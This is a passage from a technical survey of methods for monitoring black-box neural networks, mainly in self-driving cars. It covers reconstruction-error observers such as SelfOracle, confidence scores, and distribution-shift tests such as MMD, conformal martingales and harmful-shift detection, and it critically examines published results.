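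The experiment covered three driving networks on three tracks. On each track, each network drove one simulation in normal conditions and seven with rain, snow, fog, a day-and-night cycle or a combination of these, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. Stocco and Calzana divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection if it came in the window that ended 50 frames (more than four seconds) before a failure.

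The study tried several ways of scoring an image. The recurrent network predicts each frame from the frames before it. DeepRoad, an earlier method, compares an image's features with those of the training images. The following results are for ε = 5%.

| Scoring method | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
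| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Recurrent network | 0.92 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the rate in the results is 4.6% for the setting that detects 77% of failures. With three-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm a minute. With ε = 1%, the variational autoencoder raised a false alarm in only 0.2% of normal windows, or about once every 25 minutes, but its detection rate fell to 56%.

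The recurrent network separated failures from normal driving about as well as the variational autoencoder did, but it caught only 10% of the failures because its threshold was too high. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of normal windows but flagged none, so the fitted distribution probably did not match the errors in later driving. Engineers can detect this mismatch by counting alarms on a new recording of normal driving, which requires no examples of failures.

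The false alarm rates for normal conditions come from the same three tracks the autoencoders were trained on, so they don't measure how often SelfOracle would raise an alarm on an unfamiliar road in good weather. Stocco and Calzana also found that performance hardly declined when they required warnings up to six seconds ahead. They caution that this may be partly because the weather in their simulations worsened gradually.

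### Confidence in the output

An observer that watches outputs can use the model's confidence to detect anomalies. The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced in 2016, flags an input when its highest softmax score falls below a threshold. If the model returns scores, this method needs no second network or further queries. The idea is that an unfamiliar input should not closely resemble any one class, so its scores should spread over several.

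Softmax scores often fail to reveal anomalies because they only compare the classes with each other. In a two-class classifier, logits of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.993. Logits of −5 and −10 give the same probability, although they may indicate little evidence for either class. An observer can distinguish these cases from the logits but not from the probabilities alone.

The top probability also depends on the size of the logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, but multiplying both by five raises it to 0.993. Many networks consist of linear pieces, so their logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and the top probability can rise with them.

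Training also increases confidence. The usual penalty for a training example is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The penalty falls from 0.105 at p = 0.9 to 0.010 at p = 0.99, so higher confidence still reduces it after the network gets the label right. The penalty is computed only on the training data, so the network is not trained to be uncertain about other inputs.

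Henriksson and colleagues propose measuring the share of images an observer can still accept once it has restored the classifier's original accuracy. Their classifier was right on 91.9% of its ordinary test images. When they added an equal number of images from another collection and counted every answer on those as wrong, its accuracy fell to about 46%. An observer can raise the accuracy again by rejecting the least confident answers, but if it has to reject nearly every image to get back to 91.9%, it is of little use, even if its AUROC looks respectable.

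A network that returns only a steering angle has no softmax score to monitor, so an observer of its outputs has to check whether the angles themselves are plausible.

### Consistency between frames

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) describes "model assertions", which are rules about how a model's inputs and outputs should behave. One such rule, which needs only the class labels, detects flickering. If the road-scene network detects a pedestrian in one frame, misses them in the next and detects them again in the third, it probably made a mistake in the second frame, because people do not disappear and reappear within a tenth of a second.

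The observer cannot recognise a flicker until the mark returns, and by then that error is over. The alarm is therefore more useful as a warning about later frames. Raising the alarm as soon as a mark disappears would be faster, but would also cause a false alarm whenever a pedestrian steps behind a parked van.

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, independently each time. At ten frames a second, the seen-missed-seen pattern has about an even chance of occurring within a second. But if the network never detects the pedestrian, the pattern never occurs. Successive frames are slightly altered copies of each other, so the check resembles a perturbation test without the extra queries and, like one, misses stable errors.

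Rules can also compare the output with data from another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues mention monitors that use distance sensors to check whether a vehicle can stop before it reaches an obstacle, whatever the obstacle is. But they argue that usually no second source can confirm an object's class without machine learning. In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), Klingner, Bär and colleagues add that what counts as consistent depends heavily on the task, so engineers have to write new rules for each one.

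### Predicting the model's performance

According to Houben and colleagues, an anomaly-detecting observer can also use pairs of inputs and outputs to predict how well the black box is performing. For the road network, such an observer would estimate the mIoU of each map. The carmaker could then set a minimum acceptable mIoU, which is easier to interpret than a limit on reconstruction error.

Klingner and colleagues make this prediction with the help of a second task whose errors the car can measure. A depth network estimates from the camera image how far away each pixel is, and a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the actual distance at many of these pixels. The depth accuracy A is the share of measured pixels at which the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the measurement. For an object 20 metres away, any estimate between 16 and 25 metres counts as correct. The predicted segmentation quality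 is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mIoU}} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 A + \theta_2 A^2 .$$

Fitting the three parameters requires images with both the true class of every pixel and the true distances. Klingner and colleagues had 200 such images and used 50 for fitting and 150 for testing. To obtain a wide range of performance from so few images, they added two kinds of noise and two kinds of adversarial attack at twelve strengths. The depth network itself learned from about 29,000 unlabelled video frames by using its estimates to reconstruct each frame from its neighbours.

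They compared separate networks for the two tasks with networks that share some of their layers.

| Shared layers | Correlation of mIoU and depth accuracy | Average prediction error, in points of mIoU | mIoU on undisturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 7.55 | 35.0% |
| Encoder | 0.84 | 5.33 | 39.4% |
| Encoder and four decoder layers | 0.88 | 4.07 | 33.9% |

A buyer of a black-box network can build only the version in the first row. Its average error of 7.55 points is large for a segmentation network that reaches 35% at best, but it may still be accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance. With a shared encoder, averaging over eleven frames taken ten seconds apart reduced the error from 5.33 to 3.02 points. This delays the prediction by 50 seconds, which is acceptable for nightfall but not for a sudden patch of fog.

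The test used the same four kinds of disturbance as the fitting, so it is unclear how well the parameters would work in rain or snow. Collecting labelled images in those conditions would make it possible to check, but would also make the method less appealing.

While the car is driving, this method predicts mIoU from depth accuracy, without using the segmentation map. The map is used only during fitting, to learn how depth accuracy relates to mIoU. If the segmentation misses a pedestrian in a frame where the depth estimates are good, the predicted mIoU therefore stays high. The method of Haldimann and colleagues instead generates an image from the map and compares it with the camera image, so it can show where in the map the error lies.

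### Whether two networks fail together

SelfOracle uses the errors of an autoencoder to assess a driving network, and Klingner and colleagues use the errors of a depth network to assess a segmentation network. Both methods assume that the two networks perform poorly on the same images.

The argument for this assumption is strongest when both networks were trained on the same data. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* explains that both networks can then handle inputs similar to those data relatively easily. If the training images contain no snow, the driving network has not learned to steer in snow and the autoencoder has not learned to reproduce it. A high reconstruction error thus indicates a gap in the training data that affects both networks.

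According to the same paper, the main criticism of SelfOracle is that its only connection with the driving network is their shared training set. SelfOracle's autoencoder has to reproduce trees, clouds and buildings because they fill much of the image, whereas the driving network can ignore them as long as it finds the edges of the road. An unusual building may therefore cause a large reconstruction error without affecting the steering, while a faded lane marking may disrupt the steering but change only a few pixels.

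SelfOracle's results support both sides. In changed conditions, the variational autoencoder raised an alarm before 77% of failures but in only 12% of normal windows, so its errors were clearly related to those of the driving networks. But the results for the three networks suggest that it mostly responded to the weather:

| Driving network | Windows before a failure | Windows with an alarm | Genuine alarms |
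|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 453 | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 489 | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 490 | 20% |

Chauffeur failed much less often than the other two, yet SelfOracle raised about as many alarms for it, as expected of an observer that uses only the image. Using only the image also explains why SelfOracle did worse than ThirdEye on networks with deliberately introduced faults, where the images were normal.

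Klingner and colleagues, who studied a different pair of tasks, found that sharing an encoder raised the correlation between the two networks' performance from 0.67 to 0.84, so networks do fail together more often when they use the same features. The separate networks had also learned from different sets of images, which probably lowered the 0.67 figure. On undisturbed images, however, they found little correlation even with shared layers. They conclude that their method works because noise and attacks damage both outputs, not because some images are harder than others for both tasks.

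The assumption therefore has reasonable support for disturbances strong enough to affect almost any network, but little for errors on ordinary images. SelfOracle's experiment could not test such errors, because the researchers had trained the driving networks until they completed several laps in normal conditions without failing.

### Unusual images with a high likelihood

Some generative models assign a probability density p(x) to every image, and an observer could raise an alarm whenever this density falls below a threshold. This test can fail badly, although it seems more direct than measuring reconstruction error. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several such models on the small photographs of CIFAR10 and then gave them pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the photographs, even those they had been trained on. Models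 trained on house numbers did assign lower densities to photographs.

One explanation is that the point of highest density need not resemble the data. Consider a model in which each of the 3,072 colour values of a small image varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of one. The log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2 + \text{constant},$$

so the most probable single image is uniform grey, with every value at zero. Its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. But the model would practically never generate it, because almost all samples lie about 55 units away from it. Images that vary less than the training data lie closer to this centre and get higher densities. House numbers have less contrast than photographs, so they fit this pattern. An observer can allow for it by also rejecting images whose density is unusually high.

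Joan Serrà and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2019. They found that the densities largely follow an image's simplicity, measured by how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, and they proposed correcting the score for the compressed size. In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows, one family of these models, mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. These relations are similar in many kinds of image, so they are a poor guide to what an image shows. The explanations are compatible, and all suggest that density measures something other than whether the content is familiar.

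For the carmaker, this is a problem in fog, which lowers contrast and hides detail. A density model trained on clear streets could score a foggy street as more normal than a clear one. An autoencoder does not compute a density, but it may have the same weakness because smooth images are easier to reconstruct. The black image in the two-pixel example is an extreme case.

### Comparing monitors

In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the same small image classifier. The input monitor learns to reconstruct images of each class, the hidden-layer monitor is the box method of Henzinger and colleagues, and the output monitor is ODIN. They built 79 test sets by combining ordinary images with new classes, noise, sensor failures, changes such as snow or rotation, and adversarial attacks. They set all thresholds using only ordinary images, since nobody can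 collect every kind of unusual image in advance.

Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where TP and FP are the numbers of genuine and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of inputs that the monitor accepted rightly and wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect monitor, about 0 for one that raises alarms at random, and negative for one that does worse than that. An observer with 80 genuine alarms, 45 false ones, 20 missed failures and 855 correctly accepted outputs has an MCC of 0.68. These are some of the benchmark's results for finding unusual images:

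| Ordinary images | Unusual images | Input monitor | Hidden-layer monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | German traffic signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German traffic signs | The same in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German traffic signs | The same in heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | The same in heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
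| CIFAR10 photographs | Adversarial attacks | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and a statistical test showed no significant difference among the three. The input monitor had both the best and the worst individual results. It recognised traffic signs in snow very well but did worse than chance in fog.

The monitors also made results worse on ordinary images. Without a monitor, the classifier's MCC was 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.74 on photographs. With a monitor that could cancel its answers, the MCC fell to 0.50–0.64 on the signs and 0.53–0.64 on the photographs. A car that used these monitors would have discarded many correct answers in ordinary driving.

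The figures shouldn't be taken too literally. The classifier had only about 100,000 parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds would have produced different results. Some of the published rates also contradict each other. In a test that mixed German signs with photographs, about 80% of the images were unusual according to the figures for two of the monitors, but 17% were according to those for ODIN, although all three received the same images. The roles of usual and unusual images may have been swapped in places. MCC is safer to rely on because it stays the same if the roles are swapped throughout.

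Two 2026 experiments, the runway test by Dario and colleagues and the factory test by Dong and colleagues, included monitors that used only inputs or only outputs on more realistic tasks. Neither compared a wide range of detectors, but the runway image check and the factory confidence threshold both missed most of the networks' errors on ordinary images.

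## Detecting a change in the stream of inputs and outputs

When a car drives through a country whose streets were not in its neural network's training data, thousands of consecutive images may be slightly unusual, but none unusual enough to raise an alarm on its own. An observer can still detect this domain shift, a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use, by examining many images together.

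### Why observers use windows

One odd image is weak evidence of a change, because normal driving also produces odd images, such as the glare at the end of a tunnel. Suppose an observer flags each image whose reconstruction error exceeds a set limit, and that it flags 5% of images in normal driving and 20% after a change in the weather. If every flag raises an alarm, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is only 20%. Both rates improve if the observer instead counts the flags in a window, which is the batch of recent inputs or outputs that it compares with reference data from normal operation. With a window of 100 images and an alarm at 11 or more flags, the false alarm rate is about 1% and the detection rate about 99%.

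These figures assume the images are independent. A hundred successive frames cover only ten seconds of driving and show much the same scene, so a low sun could cause a flag in every one. Sampling frames further apart makes them less alike, but the window then takes longer to fill.

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) give a safety reason for looking at more than one output. Engineers usually design critical systems so that no single failure leads directly to an accident. Such a system can tolerate one mistake by a model, but the longer the model keeps failing, the more likely it is that another component fails during the same period. Kaakai and Raffi therefore want separate monitors for the present, the recent past and the near future. They had built only the monitor for the present, for a Renault model that inspects photographs of welds, which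 they treat as a black box. In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught at least 90% of the clearly blurred, dark or overexposed images, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false.

The best window size depends on the method. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that methods generally detected shifts more often with larger windows, although one did well even with the smallest. Collecting the images and computing the result both delay the alarm.

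### Maximum mean discrepancy

A window can have the same average as the reference data and still differ from them, for instance by being more spread out. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences of any kind. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel of width σ is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets. For reference points x₁ to x_m and window points y₁ to y_n, the unbiased estimate of its square is

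$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a point with itself, because each would add 1 and make the estimate too high on average. If both sets come from the same distribution, the estimate averages zero, so it is sometimes negative.

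If the reference is {0, 1}, the window is {2, 3} and the kernel has a width of 1, the two points within each set are one unit apart and have a similarity of 0.607. The four pairs between the sets have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.769.

A permutation test shows whether such a value is surprising:

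1. Pool the reference and the window, shuffle the points and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
2. Compute the MMD estimate for this split, and repeat the procedure many times.
3. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the random splits exceed, and raise an alarm if the actual estimate is above it.

The four points in the example can be split in six ways. The original split and its mirror image give 0.769, and the other four give −0.124 or −0.645. Because a third of the splits give a value as high as 0.769, it is no evidence of a change. With five points in each set there are 252 splits, and a complete separation of the two sets would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.8%.

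The estimate also depends on the width of the kernel. In the example, it is almost zero with a width of 0.1, because the kernel treats all the points as completely different, and with a width of 100, because it treats them as practically identical. Engineers often set the width to the median distance between the pooled points.

Arthur Gretton and colleagues described MMD tests in detail in 2012. The permutation test is valid only if the points are interchangeable when nothing has changed. A window from one street on a sunny morning is not interchangeable with reference images from months of driving, so the test could raise an alarm on an ordinary trip. Tests of this kind also become weak when each data point consists of many numbers, as an image does. Practitioners therefore often reduce each image to a few numbers, or just one, before comparing windows.

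### Reconstruction quality over a batch

Löhdefink and colleagues, whose segmentation network did so badly on American streets, reduced each image to the quality of its reconstruction. Their observer uses an autoencoder that learned from the same images as the segmentation network. They measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

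where MSE is the mean squared error of the colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a better reconstruction. At 30 dB, a typical error is about 8 steps on the scale, and at 20 dB about 25.

The observer stores a histogram of the PSNR values of all the training images. In use, it collects the PSNR values of a batch of new images and computes the earth mover's distance between the two histograms. This is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, as if they were heaps of earth. If P(μ) and Q(ν) are the shares of images in bins μ and ν, and f_{μν} is the share moved from one to the other, then

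$$\mathrm{DM} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{\mu,\nu} f_{\mu\nu}\,|\mu-\nu|, \qquad \sum_\nu f_{\mu\nu} = P(\mu), \quad \sum_\mu f_{\mu\nu} = Q(\nu).$$

Löhdefink and colleagues call the result the domain mismatch (DM). Suppose half of the training images have a PSNR of 29 dB and the other half 30 dB. If half of the new images have 27 dB and half 28 dB, both halves have shifted by 2 dB, so the distance is 2 dB. If half of the new images have 25 dB and half 34 dB, the average is 29.5 dB, the same as for the training images, but the distance is 4 dB.

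They trained one autoencoder and one segmentation network on Cityscapes, and another pair on Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of American street scenes. They then tested both pairs on both collections and on 200 images from KITTI, which come from a single German city and its surroundings. The results below are for the networks trained on Cityscapes, which had seen none of the Berkeley or KITTI images.

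| Images | Mean PSNR | Domain mismatch | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training set | 29.55 dB | 0 dB | 81.2% |
| Cityscapes, validation set | 28.24 dB | 1.31 dB | 66.7% |
| Berkeley, validation set | 21.26 dB | 8.29 dB | 26.7% |
| Berkeley, training set | 21.01 dB | 8.53 dB | 23.1% |
| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 9.41 dB | 51.1% |

To check whether the autoencoder and the segmentation network rank the collections alike, Löhdefink and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties it is

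$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d},$$

where n_c is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and n_d the number that they put in opposite orders. Five collections form ten pairs. PSNR and mIoU agree on eight of them, so τ is 0.6. For the Berkeley-trained networks they agree on nine, and τ is 0.8.

The threshold for an alarm is twice the domain mismatch of the validation set. Validation images come from the same source as the training images, so their mismatch indicates how much difference is normal. For the autoencoder trained on Cityscapes, the threshold is 2.62 dB, and both Berkeley sets and KITTI far exceed it. For the one trained on Berkeley, the threshold is 1.02 dB, and only KITTI exceeds it.

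In Löhdefink and colleagues' results, the domain mismatch equals the fall in mean PSNR to within about 0.01 dB in every case, for both autoencoders. This does not support their expectation that the domain mismatch is more reliable than the mean PSNR because a few unusual images should affect it less. The earth mover's distance equals the difference between the means when all of the earth moves in the same direction, as it apparently did here. The two would differ only if some of the new images were easier to reconstruct than the training images and others harder.

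### More unusual, but not worse

Using the domain mismatch to judge the segmentation network assumes that the network performs worse on more unusual images. KITTI is a counterexample. An observer would rate its images the most unusual because they have the lowest PSNR in the table, yet the network performs better on them than on the other two unfamiliar collections. Its mIoU is 51.1% on KITTI, nearly twice the 26.7% it reaches on the Berkeley validation set.

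The correlation of 0.6 overstates the agreement on unfamiliar images because most of the pairs are easy. PSNR and mIoU rank eight pairs of image sets in the same order, and seven of those pairs include a set of Cityscapes images, which both networks were trained for. Among the three pairs of unfamiliar collections, the two measures agree only on the two Berkeley sets, which come from the same source.

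Löhdefink and colleagues reply that the autoencoder is more sensitive to a change of domain than the segmentation network. They claim a matching order only for collections below the threshold and treat everything above it as a critical shift. That treatment is defensible for the Cityscapes-trained network, since its mIoU is still 15.6 points lower on KITTI than on the validation set, a drop for which a carmaker might well want an alarm.

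The results for the Berkeley-trained networks are harder to reconcile with this reply. The domain mismatch is 0.74 dB for the Cityscapes validation set, below the threshold, and 3.77 dB for KITTI, far above it. The observer would therefore accept the Cityscapes images and raise an alarm for KITTI, although the segmentation network performs about equally well on both, with an mIoU of 43.9% on Cityscapes and 44.1% on KITTI.

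Both autoencoders had the most difficulty reconstructing images from KITTI, perhaps because these contain more fine detail or a different kind of camera noise. As with SelfOracle, such features can raise the reconstruction error without affecting how well the network performs its task.

The evidence supports using this observer to detect a large change of domain, but not to estimate how much damage the change does. The experiment also compared whole collections of 200 to 7,000 images, mostly from many different places. It did not test the method on a window of a few hundred frames from one trip, where the histogram would be much less regular.

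### Watching the predicted labels

An observer can also look for changes in the outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and for several months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of new patients. In January, it predicts pneumonia in 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have changed. But the clinic does not know whether the model is still accurate, or how many patients really have pneumonia.

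Lipton and colleagues assume that the cause is label shift. The frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the inputs within each class, p(x|y), look the same as before. More people have pneumonia in winter, for instance, but their X-rays show the same signs. The model then confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so the frequency of each predicted label ŷ is

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y),$$

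where p stands for the training data and q for the new data. Suppose a model marks 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it marks 17% of them all. If it later marks 45%, solving the equation gives a true frequency of 50%.

To detect a shift, the observer only has to compare the predicted labels in a window with those in the reference data. Lipton and colleagues prove that the predicted labels keep their frequencies if and only if the true classes do, under three assumptions:

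- Inputs within each class look as they did in training. Fog violates this, since it changes how pedestrians look.
- Every class in the new data also occurred in the training data. A dog on the road violates this.
- The confusion matrix, which records how often each predicted label occurs with each true class, is invertible. A model that marks 10% of both healthy and ill patients violates this, because it marks 10% of patients however many are ill.

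Engineers can check the third assumption before deployment, using labelled data. The other two concern data that they have not seen yet.

This test needs only query access to the model and works even if the model returns only a label. It also avoids the difficulty of comparing images directly. In experiments on handwritten digits, it detected label shift better than kernel tests on the images, and nearly as well as a test that used the true labels. Detection improved when the classifier was more accurate.

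When the first assumption fails, the test can miss a serious loss of accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier gets 95% of each right. If fog lowers this to 60% for both, each label still makes up half of the outputs. The test can also raise needless alarms. The road network should mark fewer pedestrians on a motorway than in a city, so a window of its motorway maps will differ from the reference even if every map is perfect.

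### Testing again and again

Suppose an observer tests a new window against the reference data every minute. If each test has a false alarm rate of 5% and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, after 20 minutes and over 99% after 100 minutes. With overlapping windows the probability rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with repeated checks on simulated data whose average never changed. They used a standard lower limit for the average, which should be too high in at most 10% of cases. The limit met this requirement when they checked it once at a fixed sample size, but it was too high in more than 10% of cases when they checked it repeatedly as the data arrived.

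A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error δ among all future tests. The i-th test can receive 6δ/(π²i²), since these shares add up to δ. For δ = 5%, the tenth test may then raise a false alarm with a probability of only 0.03%, and the hundredth with 0.0003%, so later tests would miss all but very large changes. This correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores that successive tests share most of their data.

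Sequential tests control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the observer looks at the data. Classical methods for finding when a change occurred, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), also work on a stream. But according to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), these methods make strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change, which are usually unknown.

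Conformal martingales avoid these assumptions by betting against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new input a conformity score, which should be low for unusual inputs. The PSNR of an autoencoder would do.
2. Compute a p-value from the rank of this score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the new image has the second-lowest PSNR of 200, for instance, its p-value lies between 0.005 and 0.01. As long as the data are interchangeable, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
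3. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each input by a factor that is large for small p-values and equals 1 on average if nothing has changed. One such factor is $\tfrac{1}{2}p^{-1/2}$, which is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

With α = 5%, the alarm comes when the capital reaches 20. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row, starting from a capital of 1, are enough, since they raise it to 25. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing changes,

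$$P(\text{the capital ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

A player in a fair game is unlikely ever to multiply their money twentyfold, however long they play. But the capital usually shrinks during normal operation, because rare large gains have to balance many small losses. After a long run, an observer may then need a lot of evidence to regain the lost capital, so practical versions use more careful betting strategies.

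*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using conformal martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In its experiments, the martingale's capital rose sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that the martingales consistently detected only sharp changes. The martingales detected nothing if the data had shifted before monitoring began, because the new data were all alike. This matters to a carmaker that starts selling in another country, where the observer may receive only inputs from foreign streets from the first day. The martingales also produced much the same curves whether a gradual change was harmless or lowered the model's accuracy, even though the score used the true labels. The capital can also fall again after a while, as the observer adapts to the new conditions.

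### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an observer should ignore a shift unless it makes the model perform worse. They define harm through the risk, which is the model's average loss. The loss can be any measure of error between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A shift is harmful if the risk in use, R_T, exceeds the risk on the source data, R_S, by more than a tolerance ε that the user chooses:

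$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

The observer estimates both risks from labelled examples. It computes an upper limit U for the source risk from a labelled sample, and updates a lower limit L_t for the risk in use after every new labelled example. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, which is valid at all times simultaneously, so the observer can monitor continuously. It raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance. For example, if a model is wrong on 8% of 1,000 labelled source examples, the margin for sampling error is 2.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points, the threshold is 15.5%.

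When there is no harm, the method can raise an alarm only if the upper limit is too low or the lower limit is too high at some time. If the probabilities of these errors are at most δ_S and δ_T respectively, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The method uses only the model's outputs and the true labels, so it works on any black box.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on handwritten digits with blur, a zigzag line or a shift in position. Only the shift in position was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least disturbing of the three. They also tested it on small photographs with three levels of fog, using a model that returned a set of possible labels, and measured loss by how often the set missed the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently did significant harm. An observer that looks only for unusual images could raise an alarm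 in all of these cases.

If conditions keep changing, the method monitors the average risk since the start, which can delay the alarm considerably. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 25%, and the tolerance is 5 points. If the change comes after 1,000 inputs, the average passes 10% after another 333. If it comes after 10,000, the average takes another 3,333 inputs to pass 10%. These delays occur even if the observer knows every error exactly.

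Starting a new test at every point in time avoids this, but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ inputs, which is only 20 for δ = 5%. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 inputs would require δ = 0.01%. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

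### When true labels are scarce

This method requires the true labels, although they can arrive late. A lender eventually learns who repaid a loan, but nobody routinely labels the images from a car's camera.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error. They train it on labelled data before deployment and choose a limit on the estimated error that separates inputs with large errors from the rest. After deployment, the observer tracks how many inputs have estimates above this limit. The estimates do not have to be accurate as long as they are generally higher for inputs with large errors. In one set of experiments, the error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but usually at least three quarters of the inputs they flagged had large errors.

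The guarantee against false alarms holds only if inputs with small errors exceed the limit no more often than before. Amoukou and colleagues found that realistic shifts violated this assumption only slightly, but an observer without labels cannot check whether it holds. The error estimator also uses only the input, so its estimates stay the same if the right answer for that input changes, as for the lender in a recession.

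*WATCH* (2025) uses a main conformal martingale that adapts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm when a shift is too severe to adapt to. A second martingale tracks only changes in the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the cause is probably an extreme change in the inputs, but if only the main one does, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. The main martingale needs true labels because that relation can change while the inputs stay the same.

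Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many artificial ones, which come from another model or even the monitored model itself. The observer estimates the risk from the artificial labels on the inputs without true labels, then corrects the estimate using the inputs that have both kinds of label. Suppose the monitored model disagrees with 20% of the artificial labels on the first group of inputs. On the second group, its error rate is 25% when measured with the true labels and 18% with the artificial ones. The artificial labels therefore understate the risk by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 27%. This estimate is right on average even if the artificial labels are poor, but better labels make it less variable, so the alarm can come sooner.

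Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs with increasing noise and compared it with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method and a 2025 method that uses no labels in operation. The table also includes Amoukou and colleagues' results on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Method | True labels in use | Test | Delay until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
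| Podkopaev and Ramdas | One per step | Photographs with noise | About 200 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | One per step, plus 15 unlabelled inputs | Photographs with noise | About 160 steps |
| Label-free method from 2025 | None | Photographs with noise | No alarm during the test |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Census data | About 430 inputs, for the 48% of harmful shifts detected |

Zhang and colleagues measure the delays for the photographs from when the average risk passes the limit, not from when the noise begins. In a test with a language model, the questions became harder at step 200, but the average risk did not pass the limit until step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, and labels alone would have given one at about step 530. Zhang and colleagues also accepted up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and requiring a lower chance would lengthen the delays. *WATCH*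 reports little delay on harmful shifts.

The artificial labels therefore shortened the delay on the photographs by about a fifth, but detection still required true labels. For the road network, 160 steps would mean 160 hand-labelled street images. Marius Cordts and colleagues, who created Cityscapes, reported that labelling one image in detail took more than an hour and a half on average. A carmaker could label a sample of images from its whole fleet to find a decline over weeks, but this would be too slow to warn a driver who has just entered fog.

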